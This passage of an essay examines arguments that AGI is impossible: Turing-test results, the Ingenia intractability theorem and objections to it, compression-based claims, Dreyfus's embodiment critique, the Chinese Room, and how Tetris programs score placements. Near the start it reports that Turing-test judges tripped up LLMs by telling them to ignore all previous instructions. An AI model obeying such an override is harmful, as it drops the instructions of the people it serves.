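| Llama 3.1, no persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

A judge who guessed at random would take the machine for the human half the time. Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human significantly more often than that, and so more often than they chose the actual human. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't simply guessing. But the persona made a large difference, and most judges did not ask demanding questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most successful judges said something strange or tried a known trick for derailing LLMs, such as telling the other party to ignore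 all previous instructions.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the LLM for the human. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and Temtsin suggests this may be why shorter tests had produced passes. However, the experiment predates GPT-4.5, so the difference could also be due to the model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in a Finnish-language experiment that 36 people completed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 LLMs held group discussions and judged one another. They sometimes took LLMs for humans, but human traits were still partly recognisable.

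Machines do worse in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) collected 2,968 judgements of conversations between 28 people and nine systems that take in and produce speech directly, and none of the systems passed the Turing test.

Landgrebe and Smith can respond that their 2019 paper had already rejected Turing's own test as a useful criterion and set four stricter conditions. The machine has to sustain a conversation of any length without the human making a special effort, do more than react to prompts, speak, and see the other person to take account of gestures and facial expressions. A few minutes of typed messages, in which the judge always writes first, do not come close to meeting these conditions. Landgrebe and Smith could also point out that fooling a stranger during small talk is different from understanding what the stranger wants. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that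 people who agree that LLMs have passed the test still disagree about whether passing is a sign of intelligence.

These are reasonable objections to calling GPT-4.5 an AGI, but they support the mathematical argument less well, because its three supposed obstacles also apply to short typed conversations, which vary endlessly, leave things unsaid and refer back to earlier remarks. The LLMs that Jones and Bergen tested took the conversation so far into account when they wrote each message, so they did not assume that only the present state matters. If training can overcome these obstacles for five minutes, experiments are needed to find out whether it can do so for five hours or in speech. Nine speech systems failed to solve the problem, but their failure does not show that it is insoluble.

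The 2026 paper makes a testable prediction. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks do not prove their case, but they expect tests with constantly renewed material to show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. They see early confirmation in LLMs' failures on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Taken literally, the prediction already looks doubtful, because LLMs can hold conversations, and almost any conversation of more than a few turns is a sequence that nobody has written before. For a fair test, they would have to specify in advance how much a sequence must differ from the training data.

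## The argument that learning human behaviour is computationally intractable

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model of human intelligence will ever be good enough, but they do not prove it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove something similar, that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a suitable program may exist, but they think nobody can find it this way. This is a method claim, though a very broad one, because it covers every technique for learning from human data, including those not yet invented.

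### Hard problems and easy cases

Suppose you are drawing up a guest list under three conditions. Ann or Ben has to come, Ben and Cara can't both come, and Ann will come only if Cara does. With three people there are eight possible lists, and you can check them all. With 100 people there are about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them.

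In this example you don't need to check every list. If you invite Ann, you have to invite Cara, and then you have to leave out Ben. Each condition involves only two people, so each decision settles the next one, and a computer can quickly solve puzzles of this kind with thousands of guests. But if a condition involves three people, such as "Ann, Ben or Cara has to come", leaving out Ann doesn't settle which of the others to invite. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every puzzle of this second kind.

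Here, a method solves a problem "quickly" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The general guest-list puzzle is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. Problems like this are called intractable, and results about intractability usually depend on that unproved belief.

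Intractability is a worst-case claim. It means that no method is fast on *every* input, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, planning the best moves for a known sequence of Tetris pieces is also NP-hard, but programs can play the game well.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows, with no errors or bias in the data, and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia also knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even then, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

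They describe each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour as a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. The examples come from a probability distribution D. Ingenia's task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to use samples from D to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

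Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

When the program meets a random situation, it has to choose a behaviour that a human might display, and it has to do so slightly more often than random guessing would. If there are 16 possible behaviours and a human might display four of them, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The margin over guessing, ε(n), can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For situations of 100 bits and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. The learning method only has to find such a program with probability δ(n), which can be equally small.

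The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of a number k and samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some fast program M of length at most k always predicts y correctly from x, so Pr[M(x) = y] = 1.
2. Every program M of length at most k does practically no better than a coin toss, so Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−c</sup></sup>, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

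The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. The extra term in the second case quickly becomes negligible as n grows. If c is ½ and n is 10,000, the term is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, or less than 10<sup>−30</sup>, while 1/n² is still 10<sup>−8</sup>. Although the two cases are very different, telling them apart by trying every program of length k would mean testing 2<sup>k</sup> programs, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

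Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any input to Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response, set K equal to k, and run the method on the samples.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
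4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "case 1". Otherwise answer "case 2".

In case 1 a perfect program exists, so each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding a good one. If δ(n) is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. In case 2 there is no good program to find. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and it is fast. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, AI-by-Learning can't have one either. This result is called the Ingenia theorem.

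They conclude from this that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because if engineers could quickly make the pieces and put them together, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the argument rules out. They say the same applies to broad abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject the claim that AGI is inevitable, because anyone who claims this would have to show that a feasible procedure is bound to succeed.

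The theorem sets such a low standard that existing systems seem to contradict these conclusions. Writing is a form of human behaviour, and LLMs predict the next word of a text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that learning may work in simple situations but can't scale up to the complexity of real life. They tell anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough". But the theorem describes how the computation required grows as n increases. It doesn't give a value of n at which learning becomes infeasible, so it can't establish that real life is beyond that point.

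Saying that an AGI need not imitate people does not answer the argument either. Predicting what others will do is itself an intellectual task, and people do it better than chance, so an AGI would have to as well. If the theorem really applied to human behaviour, nobody could build an AGI in a feasible amount of time.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In November 2024, Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argued in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the intractability proof does not apply. According to Guerzhoy, the paper containing the proof uses the letter D for two different things. Where that paper introduces AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human responses. In the detailed proof, D can be any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, and the learning method has to work "regardless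 of the distribution".

The proof depends on the second meaning. In step 2, the method receives data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on such data, in which case it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof does show that no fast method can learn from every efficiently sampled distribution for which a good program exists. But researchers have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn.

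Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nothing in the proof depends on the data being about humans, so you could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet photographs" throughout. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have learned to do it. Someone could reply that the networks succeeded at an intractable task by luck, so Guerzhoy adds the simpler example of learning to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness. The same argument would "prove" that this task is intractable too, although it is certainly tractable.

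He compares the error to calling a particular guest-list puzzle intractable because the general problem is NP-hard, when that puzzle might contain only two-person conditions and be easy. Intractability is in any case a property of problems with infinitely many possible inputs. For any single input, there is a fast program that prints the correct answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. If human behaviour follows one fixed distribution, and a program that reproduces it exists, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would be fast. This doesn't help an engineer, who doesn't know what to print, but it means that they can prove intractability only for a family of distributions. They have not shown that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

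Van Rooij and colleagues do restrict the family by requiring that a computer can efficiently sample from D. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has pointed this out online, and answers that the restriction still allows data no human would produce, including strings that break the rules of every language. It also allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it from the output. Such behaviour would be impossible to learn to predict, but nobody has shown that people naturally behave that way.

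He also rejects the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Ingenia's because Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to cope with any distribution may make it much harder.

### What a learner has to assume

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules, for example, so a program that predicts their moves can ignore most conceivable ones. Whether a learner can exploit this structure depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

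Imagine three switches and a lamp. The switches have eight possible settings, and you have tried seven of them. Each time, the lamp was on exactly when the first switch was on. Two rules fit these observations equally well. In one, the lamp also follows the first switch at the eighth setting, as you would probably expect. In the other, the eighth setting is an exception. If every possible rule is equally likely, the lamp is as likely to be on as off at the eighth setting, and no way of guessing is right more than half the time.

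The No Free Lunch theorems generalise this example. Every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its performance is averaged over all possible functions. Pentera explains in a tutorial that this average is misleading because the great majority of possible functions have no structure, and learning those is impossible almost by definition. In practice, a method only needs to do well on the kind of function it will be applied to.

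Convolutional neural networks, which made the breakthrough on ImageNet, suit photographs because their inductive bias is to treat neighbouring points as related. LeCun's thought experiment about the scrambled optic nerve is meant to make that assumption fail. Guerzhoy suggests that some other bias might suit human behaviour, and that a method with that bias could succeed where a blind search would be hopeless. He concedes that researchers may never find such a bias.

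Children are evidence that a suitable bias exists. They learn to behave like humans within a few years, and if thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, their brains do this by a feasible computation. But evolution has shaped those brains over hundreds of millions of years, so children's success doesn't show that engineers can find an equally good bias.

A more cautious version of the theorem allows for this possibility. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch magazine about language and literature, van Rooij presented the result as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Choosing a type of network that suits the data is such an assumption.

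### Could the proof be repaired?

Guerzhoy thinks somebody could conceivably prove that learning real human behaviour is intractable, but he sees several obstacles. A proof would need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, because even if most distributions in a family are hard to learn, some method may be well suited to the one that matters.

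Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps their behaviour includes the results of arbitrarily complicated ones, such as hash functions. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is too small. They would use pen and paper, and if the training data included their notes, learning might become much easier. Without the notes, the task could be impossible for a reason that reveals no weakness in machine learning, just as nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. The algorithms people use may also all exist already as computer code, and a program could learn them from that code.

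Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) supports intractability arguments with a different result. The essay discusses a paper by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues, who argue that working out which mental processes produce a given behaviour would remain hard even with complete and error-free data. This is a bigger problem for scientists who want to explain the mind than for engineers, because, as Rapaport points out, an AGI doesn't have to reproduce the steps by which a brain gets its results. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves note that many different algorithms can sort the same list.

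Guerzhoy concludes only that the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues leaves open whether a machine can learn human behaviour in a feasible amount of time. He does not claim to have proved that it can, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. His objection is not evidence that anyone will succeed in building an AGI.

### Problems with no shorter description

Another argument, which circulated online in 2025 under the title "AGI is mathematically impossible", also tries to show that human affairs are unlearnable. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a computer can compress a piece of data. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the standard definition:

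K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is a string of zeros and ones, U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly give an incompressible string, for which no program is much shorter than the string itself. Most strings are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

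In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, ICBTheory argues that a learner can generalise only by finding a description shorter than the data, and that many real problems, particularly those involving social meaning and changing contexts, have no such description. ICBTheory concludes that no finite algorithm, however large, can learn these problems, and therefore that AGI is impossible.

Hirahara and Nanashima support the link between learning and compression by showing that whether an efficient algorithm can learn to predict a source of data depends on whether a certain kind of compression is possible. The argument's weak point is its claim that human problems are incompressible. This doesn't follow from the fact that most strings are incompressible, just as the No Free Lunch theorems don't show that learning fails in practice. Ordinary writing is full of social meaning, yet it is easy to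 compress, as zipping a text file shows.

Data can also be partly compressible. A million tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time contain about 722,000 bits of information. Nobody can compress them further or predict each toss with certainty, but a program can learn the bias and guess right 80% of the time. Finding a part of a problem that no program can compress therefore doesn't show that the problem is unlearnable.

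The wider theory behind the paper has a similar gap. *The Infinite Choice Barrier* claims that learning can't converge where extreme outcomes are so common that the average is infinite, and gives social complexity and innovation as examples. Suppose the probability of an outcome larger than x is 1/x, for every x from 1 upwards. The average outcome is then infinite, but half of all outcomes are below 2. A program can still learn from samples how likely an outcome is to exceed 2, or any other value.

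When ICBTheory presented the paper on the forum Hacker News, one reader asked, "How is your brain doing it then?" People couldn't learn to deal with social life if it had no pattern that a learner could use, so their success suggests that it has one. ICBTheory could reply that people find patterns no algorithm can find, but this would require a separate argument that the mind is not a computer, such as Penrose's. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't provide one. Where there is no pattern, both people and machines have to memorise the answers or guess.

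## The argument that intelligence needs a body and a life

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's work offers one answer to the Hacker News reader who asked how a brain copes with problems that supposedly defeat every algorithm. From the 1960s onwards, Dreyfus argued that people can see what matters in a situation without following rules, because they have bodies, needs and a culture. He thought digital computers, which have only rules and data, would never do this.

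### Seeing what matters

According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus gave the example of betting on a horse race. A sensible bettor looks at the horses' past results, but a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner could also decide the race. A program would never finish checking every possible factor, but if it ignored some, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

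Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, points out in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that people overlook decisive facts too, so the example shows only that computers can't be infallible. This is a good reply to the example, but we still need to explain how people usually manage to ignore millions of irrelevant facts.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, explains it by saying that people never start with a heap of separate facts. They experience things as "already interrelated and full of meaning". For example, a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the bread and not the number of floor tiles. If there is a cake with candles on it, she knows without working it out that she shouldn't help herself. The full argument is roughly this:

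1. Intelligent behaviour in everyday life depends on picking out what is relevant from an endless supply of facts.
2. Rules alone can't do this, because a person or machine would need further rules to decide when each rule applies, and so on without end.
3. People can do it because their bodies, needs and culture make some things stand out from the start.
4. A digital computer has no body, needs or culture, and can only apply rules to separate pieces of data.
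5. So no digital computer can match human intelligence.

Dreyfus wrote that an artificial nervous system would be intelligent if it were sufficiently like the human one and had sense organs and a body. His impossibility claim therefore covers digital computers, including any that control a robot, but allows for other kinds of artificial mind.

### Dreyfus and the chess programs

In his 1965 report, Dreyfus distinguished two things that chess players do: "counting out", or going through possible moves and replies one at a time, and "zeroing in", or noticing where on the board something interesting is happening. He quoted a player thinking aloud, who first noticed an undefended rook and only then started to calculate. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking everything, because people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move.

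Dreyfus thought the player could not have done the checking unconsciously. If an unconscious search is fast and accurate enough to find the rook, he asked, why doesn't it continue until the best move comes to mind? Papert warned against drawing conclusions from how thinking feels, noting that when he looks at a clear blue sky, he sees no sign of the separate cells in his retina.

Dreyfus also reported that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's program in 1960. He counted chess and Go among the activities digital computers could not master, and wrote that significant progress on them would require an entirely different sort of computer.

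In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That was true of the sentence, but his report had also predicted little progress.

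Mac Hack was the first chess program to enter human tournaments and earn a rating, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*. ChessBase reports that it beat a player rated 1500, about the level of an ordinary club member. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would count the program as significant progress. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not world champion, he was only denying that computers could be superhuman. If he said yes, his method for finding the limits of computers had already failed once, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere.

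In 1972 Dreyfus admitted the defeat, called himself a "rank amateur" and noted that Mac Hack had lost all its tournament games in the previous two years. He wrote that this was just what one would expect, given the limitations of digital computers. He also pointed to Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

It took forty years, and Papert's figures help to explain both the delay and the eventual success. A typical position offers about seven legal moves in draughts and about 30 in chess. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 118,000 sequences in draughts (7<sup>6</sup>) but 729 million in chess (30<sup>6</sup>). Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, could get through 729 million in less than four seconds. Papert had complained in 1968 that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the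 "puny machines" of the first decade, without ever asking what one with a million times the capacity could do.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, treated Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a limited kind of achievement. In his review *AI as Sport* (1997), he described it as the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. Deep Blue's methods fit Dreyfus's account of how computers and people differ, since it counted out possible moves on a scale no human could. But its victory also showed that Dreyfus was wrong to think counting out could never be enough for chess.

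A defender of Dreyfus can rightly say that chess is a special case, because everything relevant is on the board and a computer doesn't have to work out which facts about the wider world matter. Deep Blue therefore does not refute his general argument. But Dreyfus himself had put chess beyond the reach of computers, so his argument was a poor guide to what they would be able to do.

### Fjelland: computers are not in the world

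Fjelland (2020), in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*, revives Dreyfus's argument for the age of machine learning. Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian physicist and philosopher, reasons along these lines:

1. Much human knowledge is tacit, which means that people can use it but can't put it into words. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an example.
2. Nobody can write a program containing knowledge that nobody can put into words.
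3. People acquire tacit knowledge by growing up in a culture and acting in the world. Computers are not in the world, so they can't learn as people do.
4. Computers therefore cannot have general intelligence.

Fjelland considers the objection that neural networks and huge data sets have made Dreyfus's argument obsolete. He answers that they have produced impressive systems for particular purposes without bringing AGI much closer. But neural networks do undermine step 2, because they can acquire knowledge that nobody has put into words. Most people can't say how they recognise a friend's face, and engineers can't write down the rules either, yet a network can learn to do it from examples.

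That leaves step 3. Fjelland says that AGI is impossible in principle, but the fact that computers don't grow up in a culture only shows how people have used them so far. To reach his conclusion, he needs a reason why no computer could ever take part in the world, for instance by controlling a robot that lives among people for years.

### Uses that nobody can list

A more recent argument supplies a possible reason. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from the idea of an affordance, which is something that an object or situation allows an agent to do. A coin, for example, is for paying, but it can also tighten a screw, scratch a lottery ticket or settle who goes first. Their argument is:

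1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
4. So no algorithm can find and exploit new affordances as organisms do, and AI that consists of algorithms cannot become AGI.

Step 2 is plausible, but step 3 does not follow from it, because a program can test possibilities that nobody has listed. Nobody can list all the whole numbers, yet a short program can tell whether any given one is even. A robot that needs to prop a door open could check the size and weight of every object in reach, including objects its programmers had never seen.

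Roli and colleagues could reply that somebody still had to tell the robot that size and weight matter, and that a new use may depend on a property nobody thought of. This objection is better, and it is close to Dreyfus's problem of relevance. It works against programs with a fixed set of concepts, but a learning system can form new ones. The paper also claims that machines lack actions arising from their own internal history. A commenter in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper “How Organisms Come to Know the World”* responds that LLMs have gigabytes of such history in the numbers they learned during training.

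An AGI would only have to be about as inventive as people are, and people don't find every possible use of every object. Travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before wheeled ones became common.

In a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) bases the argument on life. He says organisms can set their own goals because they continually make and repair themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals come from outside. This may be a good reason to deny that a chess program wants to win, but it is a weaker reason to deny that a machine could be an AGI. Bacteria also make themselves but can't do algebra, and a machine could be capable of any intellectual task and still do only what people asked.

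### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument often appears alongside these arguments, but it reaches a different conclusion, that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the shapes that the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle says that a computer running the same rules has nothing that the man lacks, so it would not understand them either.

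One popular reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Others propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras would only give the man more symbols to shuffle, so he disagrees with anyone who thinks a body would solve the problem.

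Whoever is right, the thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are perfect. It implies nothing about which tasks a computer can perform, so no result from a game or benchmark could be evidence for or against it. It is relevant to AGI only if the definition of AGI requires understanding as well as ability. By contrast, Dreyfus, Fjelland, and Roli and colleagues all claim that there are things computers will not be able to do.

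### Tetris players who turn pieces in order to think

The best experimental evidence about thinking and acting in Tetris comes from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994). They recorded the timing of players' keystrokes along with the state of the game. They also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that played the way a person should according to standard theories of the mind. Before moving a piece, it took in the screen, identified the piece and the outline of the stack, chose the best place and worked out the necessary key presses. An earlier report on the same research, *Some Epistemic Benefits of Action* (1992), drew on data from more than 30 people.

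RoboTetris turns a piece only to get it into its final position, but people turned pieces more than that requires. An L piece, for example, should need an average of 1.5 turns. It arrives in one of four orientations at random and a key press always turns it the same way, so it should need 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns equally often. Players often started turning a piece 400 to 600 milliseconds after it began to appear, and occasionally within 100 milliseconds, when they could not yet have decided where to put it.

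Kirsh and Maglio conclude that players turn pieces partly to make thinking easier. They call this an "epistemic" action, as opposed to a "pragmatic" one, which brings the player physically closer to the goal. They describe several uses for it:

- **Seeing the piece sooner.** Pieces enter the screen one row at a time, and turning one can reveal its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds early. Players did this more often when neither the visible squares nor the column showed which piece it was. They were evidently using the column as a clue, although none of them reported noticing that different pieces start in different columns.
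- **Avoiding mental rotation.** A key press can turn a piece by 90 degrees in about 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that doing the same in one's head takes 800 to 1,200. The estimate comes from a pilot test of only three players, but the gap is large.
- **Checking the column.** Players could drop a piece straight to the bottom. Before about 1% of drops, they first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count the squares. Intermediate players dropped pieces from an average of 13 squares up, but from 19 when they had made this check. For experts the figures were 16 and 20. The check was more common when a misjudgement was more likely.

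Maglio and Kirsh found in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* that as people learned the game, they became faster but also undid a larger proportion of their own moves, so these extra moves are not just beginners' mistakes.

The research supports part of Dreyfus's view, because it shows that skilled people use action as part of thought even when they have almost no time. It does not show that a machine must do the same. Turning a piece on the screen helps people because they are slow at turning it in their heads. A program that receives the whole shape as data can compute all four orientations almost instantly, so it doesn't need to turn the piece on the screen to see how it would fit.

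Engineers can design a machine to act when acting would help it find something out. Kirsh and Maglio suggest that a planning program should keep track of what the player knows as well as where the pieces are. Moving a piece to the wall and back would then count as a change, even though the piece ends up where it started.

### Giving a machine a body, or doing without one

Robots already have bodies of a sort, and agents such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 act in simulated worlds. They can try something and see what happens, as the Tetris players did. This answers the claim that computers can never act in a world, but it would not have satisfied Dreyfus, because his argument covered robots controlled by digital computers. A robot doesn't get hungry, and it has had no childhood. Someone who thinks hunger and a childhood are essential to intelligence can still reject the reply, but then has to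 explain which intellectual tasks a machine will fail at without them.

Learned networks challenge Dreyfus's argument more directly. His main targets were programs built on hand-written rules for intelligent behaviour, and he was right that this approach faced deep difficulties. A neural network also follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about chess, birthday cakes or horse racing. AlphaGo, which ran on digital computers, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions. This allowed it to concentrate its search on a few possibilities, which is much like zeroing in.

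Dreyfus's own concessions strengthen this reply. He accepted that a digital computer can simulate a device that works with continuous quantities if a precise mathematical function relates the device's input to its output. He also accepted that an artificial nervous system with a body could be intelligent. If such a function describes what that nervous system does, a digital computer could in principle do it too. Step 4 of his argument therefore also needs the premise that no such function exists, and the way skilled action feels from the inside can't establish that.

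The third reply is that a machine may get the same results in a different way. Translation is a better test of this than chess, because choosing the right word depends on context and general knowledge. In 1972 Dreyfus called machine translation the field's "most unequivocal failure". Five American government agencies had spent about $20 million on it, and according to an official report in 1966 there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. LLMs, which have no bodies, now translate everyday texts well enough for ordinary use, and in Jones and Bergen's experiment GPT-4.5 held short conversations in which most judges took it for a human.

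But LLMs learned to do these things from text written by people who did have bodies, needs and a culture. A defender of Dreyfus could revise his argument to say that LLMs rely on what people learned by living, and will do badly wherever people have never written down what they know. This is a claim about one method, training on text, and researchers can test it, for example by asking a model to handle unfamiliar objects through a robot. It gives no reason to think that a machine could not learn the missing knowledge from cameras, touch sensors and practice.

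## How specialised programs play Tetris

Tetris programs can calculate the result of every possible placement before moving a piece. They usually score each resulting board with a formula called an evaluation function and pick the placement with the highest score. The best of these programs clear tens of millions of lines in an average game, using formulas with fewer than ten adjustable numbers.

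### Scoring a placement

A placement consists of an orientation and a column. The square O piece looks the same in every orientation, so it has nine placements on an empty board ten columns wide. An L piece has 34: nine for each of its two upright orientations and eight for each of the two flat ones.

For every placement, the program measures certain features of the board that would result. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose that it uses four features:

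- total height, the sum of the heights of all columns
- holes, the number of empty squares with a full square somewhere above them
- bumpiness, the sum of the height differences between neighbouring columns
- lines cleared by the move

Suppose also that the weights are −1, −4, −1 and +1. An O piece arrives on a board six columns wide. The program compares placement A, in columns 4 and 5, with placement B, in columns 1 and 2.

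```
Before    A: landed    A: row cleared    B: landed
......    ......       ......            OO....
......    ...OO.       ......            OO....
###..#    ###OO#       ...OO.            ###..#
####.#    ####.#       ####.#            ####.#
```

| Feature | Weight | Placement A | Placement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total height | −1 | 8 → −8 | 13 → −13 |
| Holes | −4 | 1 → −4 | 0 → 0 |
| Bumpiness | −1 | 2 → −2 | 6 → −6 |
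| Lines cleared | +1 | 1 → +1 | 0 → 0 |
| **Sum** | | **−13** | **−19** |

The program chooses A, which clears a line but buries an empty square. If the weight for holes were −12, A would score −21 and B would still score −19. The program would then choose B and leave the gap open for a T piece, which could later fill it exactly and clear two lines. The weights determine how the program plays, and most research on Tetris programs has been about finding good ones.

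### Weights set by hand

An early program from 1996 used only two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column. It cleared about 30 lines per game on a board 10 wide and 16 high, according to Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, a review of the field. Until 2008 the best program was the work of Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average Tetris player. He chose six features and set their weights by trial and error:

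score = − landing height + eroded cells − row transitions − column transitions − 4 × holes − wells

Landing height is the height at which the piece comes to rest. The program calculates eroded cells by multiplying the number of lines cleared by the number of the piece's own squares in those lines. A row transition is a change from full to empty, or back, between neighbouring squares in a row, so a ragged board has many of them. Column transitions are the same changes between neighbouring squares in a column. A well is a narrow shaft with full squares on both sides. The program deducts 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points for a well three squares deep, because deep wells force the player to wait for an I piece.

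Dellacherie's program averaged 660,000 lines over 56 games on a standard 10×20 board under the original rules, where a piece must enter at the top and needs room to move sideways. Most researchers use simplified rules, where the program picks a column and an orientation and the piece drops straight in from above the board. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) tested Dellacherie's formula under the simplified rules and measured about 5.2 million lines, roughly eight times as many.

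### The cross-entropy method

Nobody has a formula for the number of lines that a set of weights will clear, but, as the university course page *Building a tetris AI* points out, anyone can measure it by playing. The cross-entropy method needs nothing more. István Szita and András Lőrincz applied it to Tetris in 2006, in these steps:

1. Give each weight a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100.
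2. Draw 100 random sets of weights from the curves.
3. Play one game with each set and count the lines.
4. Keep the ten sets that cleared the most.
5. For each weight, move the mean of its curve to the average of the ten values. Set the variance to the variance of those ten values, plus a small extra amount called noise.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the weight for holes averages −8 in the ten best sets, with a variance of 9. If noise adds 4 to the variance, the next round draws this weight from a curve with mean −8 and variance 13, so about two-thirds of the new values will lie between −11.6 and −4.4. After many rounds, the curves settle around weights that produce good play.

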